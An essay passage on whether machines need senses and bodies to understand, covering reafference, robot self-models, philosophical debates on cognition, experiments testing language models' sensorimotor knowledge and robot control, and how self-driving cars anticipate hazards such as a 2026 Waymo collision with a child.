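There is one thing a machine can do with its own actions that images alone don't allow, which is to work out which changes it caused. The German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described in 1950 how an animal might do this. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, define the two terms they introduced: reafference is any effect on an organism's senses that its own actions cause, and exafference is any effect with an outside cause. A machine can separate them in four steps:

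1. It sends a command to a motor and keeps a copy.
2. It uses the copy to predict how its sensor readings will change if nothing else moves.
3. It measures how they actually change.
4. It subtracts the prediction from the measurement and attributes the remainder to something other than its own action.

Suppose a camera turns 10 degrees to the right. A distant object that stays still should shift 10 degrees to the left in the image. If it shifts 14 degrees to the left, then, counting shifts to the left as negative,

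$$\text{remainder} = \text{observed shift} - \text{predicted shift} = (-14^\circ) - (-10^\circ) = -4^\circ.$$

The object itself has moved 4 degrees to the left. If it had stayed still, the remainder would have been zero. *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect* suggests this may be why the world seems steady to us even though our eyes jump about three times a second.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested the idea on flies. A fly turns to follow its surroundings when they shift, but not when its own voluntary turn causes the shift. The reflex might switch off while the fly is moving, or the fly might subtract a prediction of the shift from what it sees. To find out which, they rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the direction in which the view shifts. If the reflex switches off, this shouldn't matter. If the fly subtracts a prediction, the prediction now has the wrong sign,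 so the fly should mistake its own turn for a large movement of the world, turn to follow it, and cause more apparent movement. *A History of Corollary Discharge* reports that once the fly started to move in either direction, it circled continuously.

The calculation is correct only if the camera turned exactly 10 degrees. If the motor overshot and the camera turned 14, a still object would also leave a remainder of 4 degrees. The machine can often distinguish this error from real movement by checking the rest of the image. If only one object has a remainder, that object probably moved, but if everything has the same remainder, the machine's estimate of how far the camera turned is probably wrong.

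### What repetition can teach

A machine that acts and senses the result many times can learn what its actions cause. A recording may not be enough to learn this, even if it includes a log of the camera's movements. Suppose the person filming turns the camera to the right whenever a car drives past to the right. The turns and passing cars always occur together, so a model trained on the footage can't tell whether turning the camera makes cars drive by. A machine that turned its own camera at random moments would soon learn that this doesn't affect the traffic.

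The robot's advantage in this example comes from turning independently of the traffic. A recording from a camera that someone else turned at random would work just as well, and a robot that turned only to follow cars would do no better than the model with the footage. When a machine has two possible explanations, acting lets it choose a movement whose result would differ depending on which is correct. A machine that learns from recordings can make this test only if they happen to include such a movement.

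In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that today's robots make little use of this advantage. Animals build world models by acting from the start, and in people language comes later. Most vision-language-action models start with language and interact with the world only briefly, if at all, at the end of training.

### Robots that learn their own bodies

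*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes a robot, built by Josh Bongard and colleagues in 2006, that maintained a model of its own body. When its observations disagreed with the model, the robot chose motor actions to test candidate models, measured the results and kept the models that predicted them best. It then used the updated model to learn a new way of moving. After losing a leg, it identified what had changed and found a new gait.

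Other robots have since learned such models from cameras. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts whether a robot's body will occupy a given point in space when its joints are in a given position. It was accurate to about one percent of the robot's workspace. The robot in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) started with no information about its own shape and used a single onboard camera to learn how it moves. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), researchers bent part of a robot arm, and its predictions stopped matching the camera images. Training on new images restored its accuracy.

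It would be misleading to call this self-knowledge in the ordinary sense, but it is more than tracking.

 

Such a robot can compare the results of several movements without making any of them, so it has some grasp of what would happen if it acted differently. That is causal understanding in the sense defined at the start, though it covers only the robot's own body and the space around it. It depends not only on feedback but also on the robot's ability to predict results, notice when a prediction fails and change its model.

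### What a thermostat lacks

If a sensor, an actuator and feedback were sufficient for understanding, a thermostat would understand the temperature of the room. One thing it lacks is a way to tell the changes it causes from those with other causes. It switches the boiler off when the room warms up, whether the heat came from the boiler or the sun.

In *Modes of Cognition*, the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles proposes five criteria for cognition: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. She intends them to exclude devices that run only on automatic feedback. Interpreting requires choosing between options, and therefore the possibility of choosing wrongly. Hayles thinks that language models meet a modified version of the criteria. The table gives her verdicts on language models and applies the criteria to a thermostat and to Bongard's robot.

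| Criterion | Thermostat | Bongard's robot | Language model, according to Hayles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Yes: temperature | Yes: the results of its movements | Only a "conceptual" environment, built from human texts |
| Interpreting | No: each reading has one fixed response | Yes: it selects among models of its body and can select a wrong one | Yes, through learned correlations between words |
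| Responding flexibly | No | Yes: it finds a new gait | Yes: its answers vary with context |
| Anticipating | No | Yes: it predicts the results of actions | Yes, including how people will react |
| Learning | No | Yes | Yes |

The criteria are harder to apply than they look in the table. Hayles describes an 1853 experiment in which Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. The frogs wiped the acid away with one leg, and if Pflüger cut off that leg, they used the other. Hayles classes this as inflexible and automatic, but switching legs looks fairly flexible and resembles what Bongard's robot did. The better reason for treating the frogs and the robot differently is that the robot tested and revised a model, while nothing suggests that the frogs anticipated or learned anything.

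A modern thermostat can also learn when its owner gets up and start heating beforehand. It arguably meets all five of Hayles's criteria in a small way, yet hardly anyone would say that it understands what a morning is. Hayles wants a definition of cognition broad enough to include plants, so this isn't really an objection to her. But a machine can then meet her criteria without understanding a single word. And if a text-only model meets them too, they can't be a reason to give it a camera.

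### Having something at stake

Enactivists, who think that minds arise from the activity of living bodies, have a different explanation of what the thermostat lacks. In their view, it doesn't matter to the thermostat whether the room is warm. The owner chose the temperature and gets cold if the heating fails.

The philosopher Evan Thompson contrasts machines with bacteria that swim towards sugar. Sugar is food only because bacteria use it to keep rebuilding the bodies that do the swimming. Finding sugar therefore matters to a bacterium without anyone having assigned it that goal. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, added that self-maintenance isn't enough, since a system might hold itself together until it suddenly fell apart. For things to go better or worse for the system, it must also detect that it is heading for trouble and act in time. In 2009 Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke used these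 two requirements to criticize robotics, arguing that connecting sensors to motors would not give a robot a perspective of its own.

O'Regan and Noë's missile example illustrates the enactivists' point well. O'Regan and Noë observe that if a fun fair used the missile's guidance system as a ride, good performance might require scary lunges that would be mistakes in a real missile. Nothing in the system determines which behaviour is correct. Bermejo and colleagues argue that learning to perceive requires standards of success that are standards for the agent itself, and a missile has only its users' standards.

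One common answer is to give the robot standards for judging whether the result of an action was good or bad. Pfeifer and Gomez, in *Interacting with the real world*, include such a "value system" among their design principles. Enactivists reply that an engineer chose those values, just as the owner chose the thermostat's temperature.

Functionalists reject the demand. They hold that a state counts as hunger or belief because of what triggers it and what it leads to, not because of what it is made of or how it originated. If a low battery makes a robot drop its task, look for a socket and avoid long routes in future, the low-battery signal does much of what hunger does. An enactivist can object that a flat battery only switches a robot off, while starvation kills an animal. But an engineer could easily build a robot that loses its memory when its battery runs out, and it would be strange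 if that change made the robot start to understand cups.

The enactivist can say that this adds a penalty but doesn't give the robot a living body, because the robot still doesn't produce its own parts. That is true, but it is less clear why producing one's own parts should matter for understanding anything else. A robot that can fold unfamiliar shirts has practical understanding of laundry even though it doesn't produce its own parts, and bacteria, which do, have no such understanding. There is a better case that self-maintenance matters for caring about the outcome, or for feeling anything.

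In *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024) take a position they call "robot functionalism", which is close to Harnad's. They think a robot with suitable sensors, motors and predictive models could reproduce key features of a self. They acknowledge that robots barely sense their internal condition, partly because they don't breathe or digest and so have much less to monitor. Engineers are working on self-healing materials and on robots that gather their own energy. Functionalists would count these as useful additions, while enactivists would probably ask whether the robot was keeping itself in existence or only carrying out repairs for its owner.

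### Feedback without physical sensors

Pfeifer and Gomez claim that "true intelligence always requires" interaction with a real physical and social environment. Coding agents are a good test of this claim because they learn from error messages instead of cameras. A text-only model can also write a mathematical proof in a formal language, submit it to a proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step, and revise any step the checker rejects.

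Such a model can also separate its own effects from other people's. If a test fails after the model edits a file, the cause may be the edit or something a colleague changed in the meantime. The model can undo its edit and run the test again. If the test still fails, the edit wasn't the only cause. This is even simpler with a proof checker, which always gives the same result for the same proof, so any change in the result must come from a change in the proof.

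Software has an advantage over the physical world for learning about causes, because a model can restore a program to exactly its earlier state, change one line and see what difference that line makes. A robot that drops a cup can't undo the drop and repeat it more gently. If coping with new problems and knowing what would have happened otherwise are signs of understanding, a good coding agent can show both when it works with programs.

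Pfeifer and Gomez would object that this world is too orderly. They contrast chess, logic and virtual machines, which have precisely defined states, with the real world, where information is always limited, things change by themselves and predictions are only partly reliable. The objection is strong against the proof checker but weaker against large software systems, where servers fail, other people make changes and nobody knows how all the parts fit together. It also concerns how difficult an environment is, and an environment can be difficult without being physical.

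Even some enactivists don't insist on bodily movement. Bermejo and colleagues accept that the activity needed for learning may be almost entirely invisible from outside, as when people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, learn to use a brain-computer interface. This example makes it harder to argue that feedback has to pass through muscles or motors. It doesn't show that a coding agent meets the demand for self-maintenance, because people with locked-in syndrome have living bodies.

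Defending the need for sensors by calling error messages physical, since they are electrical signals in a chip, is no more helpful than counting a keyboard as a sensor. It is more reasonable to accept that feedback can work without physical sensors and to ask what the feedback is about. A coding agent could write the software for a robot's hand, test it in a simulation and correct it a thousand times, but what it learned about gripping a wet glass would be only as good as the simulation.

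## Experiments on models with and without senses

Researchers measure what information a model without senses already has about colours, textures and movements, then test what changes when they give a model pictures, a camera or a body.

### What models learn from text alone

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether text-only models such as BERT represent colour words in a way that matches CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Orange looks more like red than like blue, so a model shares some of this structure if its representation of "orange" is closer to "red" than to "blue". They found a significant match, better for warm colours than for cool ones, so the models had learned something about how colours look from text alone.

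Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick ran a harder test in 2022. They drew small grids in text characters, gave language models a few examples of "left", and checked whether the models could then use "right" correctly. For colours they used RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue as three numbers. Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often apply words it had been given no examples of. It seems to have already learned fairly well how directions and colours relate to one another, and to have needed only a few examples to match those relations to the grids and colour codes. This match doesn't establish what the words refer to, however, and the grids were also text.

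Later work has extended these results from a few colour words to many more concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes a reverse-dictionary test, in which a model reads a description and has to supply the word. Across thousands of everyday objects, the model's internal representations resembled human concepts, although one would expect text to be most useful for this kind of task. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, cite recent evidence that language models can also reproduce people's associations between colours and adjectives.

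### Where text falls short

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, ran a larger test of the limits, using about 4,442 English words that more than 4,000 people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales cover qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, including interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body. The other five measure how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as a foot or hand.

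Xu and colleagues gave four models much the same instructions and ran each of them four times. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. Because people don't agree perfectly with each other, the researchers compared the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people. In 16 of 28 comparisons on scales unrelated to the senses or movement, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

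Looking at one scale at a time can miss how a concept fits together, so they also compared the overall arrangement of the words:

1. Treat a word as a list of its ratings in one group of scales. For the senses, that is six numbers.
2. Calculate the distance between every pair of words, $d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}$, where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the two words' ratings on scale $k$.
3. Do this separately for a person and for a model.
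4. Check whether the pairs that are far apart for the person are also far apart for the model, using a rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means that both put the pairs in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

Suppose someone rates pasta 3 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 2 and 5, and roses 4 and 0. On these two scales, the distance from pasta to noodles is 1, and the distance from pasta to roses is about 5.1. A model could get several ratings slightly wrong and still place pasta closer to noodles than to roses.

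The OpenAI models' correlations were only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on the scales unrelated to the body, but about 0.21 lower on movement. The Google models' correlations were about 0.23 lower on both. The gap therefore varied much more by model for the senses than for movement.

Xu and colleagues told the models to estimate how people would rate words. Someone who has never been able to smell could learn that most people rate roses highly for smell. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts what people report, and a good score doesn't show that the model knows what a rose smells like. The test is still useful for checking whether text contains the information needed to predict those reports, since they reflect experiences the models haven't had.

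### Whether training on images closed the gap

If images were responsible for GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, the advantage should be greatest on the scales most closely related to vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture. Xu and colleagues found this pattern. How closely a scale relates to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM.

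An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), shows the size of these changes more clearly. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the correlation with average human ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for vision, from 0.26 to 0.91 for ease of picturing, and from 0.38 to 0.58 for actions with the feet or legs, which GPT-4 doesn't have.

This is suggestive, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, about which OpenAI has published little. Learning from images probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. Only GPT-4 matched people on any sensory or movement scale, although Gemini had also learned from images. GPT-4 even matched people on taste, though human ratings for taste are almost unrelated to those for vision.

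Further training on human ratings can also narrow the gap with fewer resources. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) used this method on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. Before the training, its ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, so accepting images had evidently not helped it with this task. Training on English ratings raised the similarity between its overall arrangement of English words and the human one from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

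The model gained no new senses, so their absence can't have been what kept its scores low. It probably learned more than how to fill in the questionnaire, because it also improved in another language and on scales it hadn't practised. There is some evidence against this, as training it on similar material in the form of questions and answers hardly improved its ratings, and made no difference on 5 of the 11 scales. Most likely, GPT-4o-mini already contained a fair amount of relevant information and needed training to use it for this purpose, though the extra information still came from people with bodies.

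### Judging unusual uses of objects

Affordances are a harder test than ratings because the right answer may depend on a combination of objects that nobody has written about. In an article for The Conversation, the psychologist Arthur Glenberg and the doctoral student Cameron Jones describe giving GPT-3 scenarios that Glenberg had devised over twenty years earlier. GPT-3 rated a stone as more suitable than a paper map for fanning barbecue coals. It also rated a hairpin above a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun above a paper sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work. It did better overall than a language model from the time of the original test, but significantly worse than people.

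Glenberg and Jones attribute this to GPT-3's lack of a body. People know that a wrapper can cover hair because they know how paper folds and roughly how big a head is. They argue that a model without hands can only "fake" such judgements when it has come across something similar in text.

GPT-4 answered all three questions correctly. It couldn't be given the original test, which used the probabilities that a model assigns to words, because those weren't available for GPT-4. Glenberg and Jones suggest that it may have benefited from earlier inputs, its greater size or its training on images. They still found a question that it got wrong. It answered that a cup with the bottom cut off would hold water better than a lightbulb with the bottom cut off, though the lightbulb, turned upside down, makes a small bowl.

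The results show that GPT-3 did badly on this task, but they are weak evidence that a body is necessary. If GPT-3 had made the three mistakes because it lacked a body, GPT-4 should have made them too, unless the answers were in its training data. GPT-4's answer about the lightbulb shows that its knowledge was patchy, but people's knowledge of lightbulbs is patchy too. A more convincing experiment would give a model an unfamiliar body and test whether it can tell what that body could do with different objects, which is roughly what the robot experiments do.

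### Colour knowledge in people born blind

Many people born blind have learned that red is closer to orange than to green. Abdou and colleagues found something similar in text-only models, and language is the obvious common source.

The resemblance is weaker for individual facts. In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But the two groups reasoned about colour in similar ways. Both expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about objects the researchers had invented. The blind participants had apparently worked out what purpose colour serves in different kinds of things, even when they didn't know the colour of a particular thing.

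Text-only models can also go wrong because people seldom mention what everyone knows, such as that bananas are yellow, though they may well mention a green one. In a study of 521 common objects, also from 2021, Cory Paik and colleagues found that the colours language models associated with objects matched the skewed descriptions in text more closely than what people see. Models also trained on images were less affected. Today's models are much larger and would do better on the banana example, but the bias comes from what people choose to write, so more text of the same kind won't necessarily remove it.

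Blind people also learn from far less language than GPT-3 did. Xu and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text is equivalent to 20,000 years of human reading, while a blind adult has had only a few decades of conversation. Blind people's success shows that sight isn't necessary for a good grasp of colour, but because they have other senses, it doesn't show that so little language would be enough by itself.

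### Putting a general model in a body

If understanding space and objects requires a body, a model that learned without one should do very badly when first connected to a robot. Spinelli and Martins (2026) tested this in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, using a small two-wheeled robot and a plush penguin. After each action, GPT-5.1 received a low-resolution still image from the front camera, along with all its earlier images and reasoning. It could make the robot go forward, reverse or turn, but it had no sense of touch.

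In one run, the robot drove forward until the penguin, which had been left of centre, went out of view. GPT-5.1 wrote that the penguin was now probably off to the left, and turned the robot 25 degrees that way. In another, Spinelli and Martins asked it to knock the penguin over. It drove into the penguin, then backed up to check the result, a step many robots lack. The penguin was still standing, so the robot hit it again, backed up once more, and reported success.

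It touched the penguin in four of five trials and got stuck against a table leg in the other. When it had to knock the penguin over, it succeeded in two of five trials, found the penguin without knocking it over in one, and never found it in the other two. It also tended to approach in a clumsy spiral, and once headed towards a different penguin in the background.

The study ran only ten trials with one model, and Spinelli and Martins describe it as exploratory. They base their claim that GPT-5.1 had no experience of acting through a body on OpenAI's description of it as trained on text and images. If that is right, a model can learn something about how a view changes with movement from recorded pictures and words alone. The robot still needed a camera to find this particular penguin. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that a model must *learn* through a body of its own, but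 not against the claim that it needs sensors to act.

### More models and harder tasks

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, ran a larger test on a real two-armed robot. They gave nine general models six tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, with 20 trials of each task. The models received images from three cameras, one above the table and one on each wrist, and position readings from the arms and grippers. The models specified where each gripper should go, and software worked out the joint angles. A model got new observations after every action and could take at most 40 actions.

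The best models reached average scores of 45% to 48%, mostly by partly completing tasks. They could usually identify the next step but ran out of actions, or did something they couldn't undo, such as squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. Leet and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, grade the footage, so small differences between models may not mean much.

The bowls tested affordances in a way that Glenberg and Jones's questions could not. They were too wide for the grippers, so the robot could lift one only by pinching its side wall. Every model identified this grip, although none had learned about objects by using those grippers. Carrying it out was harder, because the walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it had caught one or closed on nothing. The stronger models learned to check by trying to lift the bowl, while the weaker ones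 often misread the gripper and let go of bowls they were already holding. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their trials, and the other four in at most 25%.

All nine models had the same cameras, arms and readings, so differences in sensors can't explain this result. Scores on the six tasks also doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, though the robot didn't change. Sensors made success possible, but how a model used them mattered at least as much.

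Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test on a simulated humanoid with a head camera, 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model first practised in five episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, against 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra succeeded in every test episode of three tasks, which were playing melodies on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart.

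Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. But every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. The software between the model and the robot's joints may have helped. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what language models can do, found that they mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints directly, and that they can't control humanoids without a controller trained beforehand.

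| Test | What the model sensed | What it controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 on a wheeled robot | One still image after each action | Forward, reverse and turning | Touched the penguin in 4 of 5 trials; knocked it over in 2 of 5 |
| Nine models on a two-armed robot | Three cameras; positions of arms and grippers | Target positions for the grippers | Best average scores 45–48% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated humanoid | A head camera | The humanoid, through code it wrote, after five practice episodes per task | Succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes |

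These tests of the models' behavior can't establish what the models learned from. Newer general models may have seen recordings of robots or practised in simulations before testing. The claim that a model had no robot training is therefore better supported for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-6.2 Astra, and even for GPT-5.1 it depends on the company's account.

### Systems built for robots

Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics 2.5 to control robots, whereas the general models had to work out how to control an unfamiliar robot from a description and a few attempts. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. According to the designer, the company just added more demonstrations.

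Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots. Until recently, models with specialised training won easily. A Chinese-language report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), covers tests on a real two-armed robot in which GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of trials across 16 tasks, up from GPT-6 Astra's 19.6% two months earlier. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

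General models are still slow. *Robot-Use Agents* reports long delays between commands, caused by the models' thinking time and limited internet speeds, and warns that the models may be less reliable than established robotic systems. Most tasks on real robots also remain unsolved, as Playground acknowledges. Still, the rankings show that a model can control a robot without long practice with one, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest claims about embodiment. But that doesn't mean bodies are irrelevant to learning, because the general models may be ahead for many reasons, including their size.

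### Comparisons that try to change one thing

In the 2023 review *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick argued that if text-only models and models with senses represent a concept in the same way, there is little basis for claiming that the senses matter to it. Commercial models almost never come in pairs that were trained on the same text and differ only in whether they were also trained on pictures.

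In a study published in 2024, Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas trained language models of several designs with and without pictures, using varying amounts of data, and tested what the models had learned about words. Pictures helped almost only when there was little text, and the benefit sometimes vanished when the models could also learn from the way words occur together. This is better evidence than any comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. It suggests that pictures make learning words more efficient, as they presumably do for children, and that enough text makes up for much of what is missing. However, the models were small, and current designs may be better at combining words with pictures.

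Fang (2026), in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*, compared different kinds of visual training. The task was to say where an object was among the 25 squares of a simulated grid. Each system turned an image into one of 64 symbols, and an identical final stage then had to work out the position from the symbol. The systems differed in what had taught them to process images:

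| How the system learned to process images | Correct positions |
|---|---|
| Predicting what happens in videos | 28.1% |
| Exploring the simulated grid | 26.1% |
| Matching images to captions | 23.1% |
| No training | 12.5% |

Fang concludes that "physical interaction" produces better symbols than training on language, but the results don't fully support this. The best system had only watched videos, without interacting with anything, so if the ranking is right, watching did slightly better than acting. The system that explored had the advantage of learning in the world where the test took place. The training data also differed in amount and kind, and each system was run only three times. The comparison does suggest that systems may learn more about location from watching how things change than from matching pictures to captions. This is plausible because captions rarely give exact locations.

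The π0.5 experiment described at the start is still the closest to a controlled comparison for action. Its developers left out one source of data at a time, but the robot data paired images with movements, so leaving it out removed both.

Robot research has a similar problem in deciding what language contributes. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, reviewed 105 papers on robots and other agents that use language. They note that task success depends on the whole system, so better cameras, more data or a better motor controller might explain a gain that researchers attribute to language. They found that 85 of the papers included comparisons that isolated the specific contribution claimed for language, but only 30 traced a result that the agent observed to a change in what it did next. If feedback matters most, as many defenders of embodiment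 believe, most of these researchers haven't looked for it.

### More information, different information or feedback

A model may improve after getting a camera or a body simply because it received more information, because it received a kind of information that text doesn't supply, or, if it was acting, because it saw the results of its actions. People who argue about embodiment tend to favour one of these explanations, but each leads to different predictions.

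If the amount of information is what matters, more text or recordings should work as well as a new sense. Several results fit this. Pictures helped word learning mostly when text was scarce, human ratings improved GPT-4o-mini without a new sense, and extra demonstrations replaced a force sensor at Physical Intelligence. But these results all concern what a machine learns beforehand, and GPT-5.1 could not have learned from any amount of training data where the penguin was that afternoon.

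If pictures supply a different kind of information from text, the gains should be concentrated in things that people see but seldom write down. Colour fits this prediction well, because people rarely write that bananas are yellow. GPT-4's large gains on vision-related scales also fit, but its success with taste doesn't. The information in pictures and text may differ less than it seems to. As Chalmers observed, software can turn an image file into text, so the information may be missing only because people don't usually write that sort of text.

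The evidence that feedback helps is clearest when a machine is using what it has already learned. No camera image or gripper reading reliably showed whether the robot was holding the bowl, so the stronger models had to lift it to find out. It is much less certain whether a machine also learns better by acting than by watching someone else act, and none of these experiments on general models settles that question.

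The humanoid test would be a good starting point. One model could practise as usual while another received a recording of the same camera images and commands, much as one kitten walked while the other rode in the gondola. Both would then write notes and face the same new scenes. If they did equally well, practice would help because of the information it produces. If the model that had acted did better, the reason might be that it could choose which movements to try, the advantage described earlier.

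## What a self-driving car understands of the road

The bowl-stacking robots had forty moves and a still table. A self-driving car has several kinds of sensor, gets feedback from its own movements many times a second, and can kill someone if it makes a mistake. Its only task is to drive. If sensing and acting can give a machine practical understanding, a car that drives well should have some, at least of roads.

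### One moment of driving

Majumdar (2023), in *Robotics*, described Waymo's system as a cycle of sensing, predicting, planning and acting. Suppose a ball rolls into the road from between two parked cars. In a system of this kind, roughly the following happens:

1. **Sensing.** The lidar, cameras and radar register the ball, and the software combines their readings with the stored map to work out where the car is.
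2. **Detecting and tracking.** The software groups the readings into objects, labels them and follows them from one instant to the next, which gives it their speeds.
3. **Predicting.** It estimates where each object and road user will go over the next few seconds.
4. **Planning.** It looks for a path that is safe and comfortable given those predictions.
5. **Acting.** It sends commands to the steering and brakes.
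6. **Correcting.** New readings arrive, and the software makes a new plan before the car has finished the old one.

Other companies built the cycle differently. Tesla's cars, as Majumdar described them, relied on cameras alone. Their software divided the surrounding space into small cubes and estimated how likely each was to contain something. It then compared possible manoeuvres by whether they would cause a collision, how uncomfortable they would be, how closely they resembled human driving and how likely a human driver would have been to intervene. The British company Wayve trained its system to drive from camera images, with few hand-designed steps and no detailed map.

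### Where the learning happens

A self-driving car does most of its learning before the trip, and feedback on the road normally corrects only its path. A system can learn to predict traffic from recordings with little hand labelling, because the next few seconds of a recording show what each road user did. Planning is harder to learn this way, since a recording doesn't show what would have happened if the car had steered differently. Tesla trained its planner partly on human demonstrations and partly on paths that a slower program had computed in advance. Wayve also relied heavily on imitating recorded driving. In simulation the software can make its own mistakes, but the simulated cars around it have usually learned to behave realistically by copying recorded drivers.

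Much of a self-driving car's skill comes from people who already knew how to drive, so it would be wrong to credit it mainly to the car's own experience. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each source contributes.

### The ball and the child

A ball in the road is harmless to a car, but a child may run after it. If the car slows before its sensors detect a child, it must be using something besides its current readings.

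The benefit of slowing is easy to calculate. If a car travels at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to start braking and then loses speed at a rate $a$, its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose a car takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows at 6 metres per second squared. At 13 metres per second, it covers 3.9 metres before the brakes act and another 14.1 while braking, so it needs about 18 metres to stop. If it has already slowed to 8 metres per second, it needs 2.4 plus 5.3 metres, or about 7.7. If a child then appears 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops with about 4 metres to spare. The faster one hits the child at about 8.5 metres per second, or 19 miles per hour.

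Something similar happened in June 2025. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a video in which two small dogs chase a ball into the road and children chase the dogs. The car braked hard when the first dog appeared. That was a good reaction, but it doesn't show that the software anticipated the children, because the dog was reason enough to brake.

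A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows the difference between reaction and anticipation more clearly. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a primary school during morning drop-off. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had crossed quickly between two stopped cars. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. She reported minor injuries.

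Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) emphasises that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles per hour before hitting her. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports the company's claim that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, is more interested in how the car was driving beforehand. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A small difference in speed could have mattered. With the delay and braking assumed for the ball, a car that slows from 17 to 6 miles per hour covers about 6.5 metres, while one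 that starts at 15 miles per hour stops in under 6 metres. The real car's delay and braking may have differed.

### Telling understanding from association

Two different processes could make a car slow for the ball, and the braking could look identical. The car may have been trained on enough examples of human drivers slowing for balls that it copies them without representing any reason to slow. Or its prediction software may assign some probability to a hidden person, and its planner may slow the car because of that.

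Changing the scene would help to distinguish these explanations. Engineers could do this in simulation, where they can keep everything else the same:

| Change to the scene | If the car only associates balls with braking | If it represents a possible child |
|---|---|---|
| The ball comes over a high wall with no gate | Slows as usual | Slows less |
| An empty pushchair rolls out instead of a ball | May not slow for anyone following it | Slows, and allows for someone following it |
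| The wind blows a round paper lantern across an empty car park | Slows if the lantern looks enough like a ball | Slows less |
| The ball comes from a gap on the left | Brakes but need not change its path | Also leaves more room on the left |

A car could pass one of these tests by luck or because a similar scene was in its training data, so results from many tests matter more than any single one. Researchers could also look inside the software, as they did with the Othello model. If they found an internal state that represented a hidden pedestrian, they could weaken it and see whether the car still slowed down.

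Human drivers might not do perfectly either. Many learners hear from an instructor that a child follows a ball, and after a few years they slow down out of habit when they see a ball. We are willing to say that they understand because they can drop the habit when it makes no sense. If a car could do the same across a wide range of scenes, it would be hard to say what its associations lacked for practical understanding.

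### The crash record

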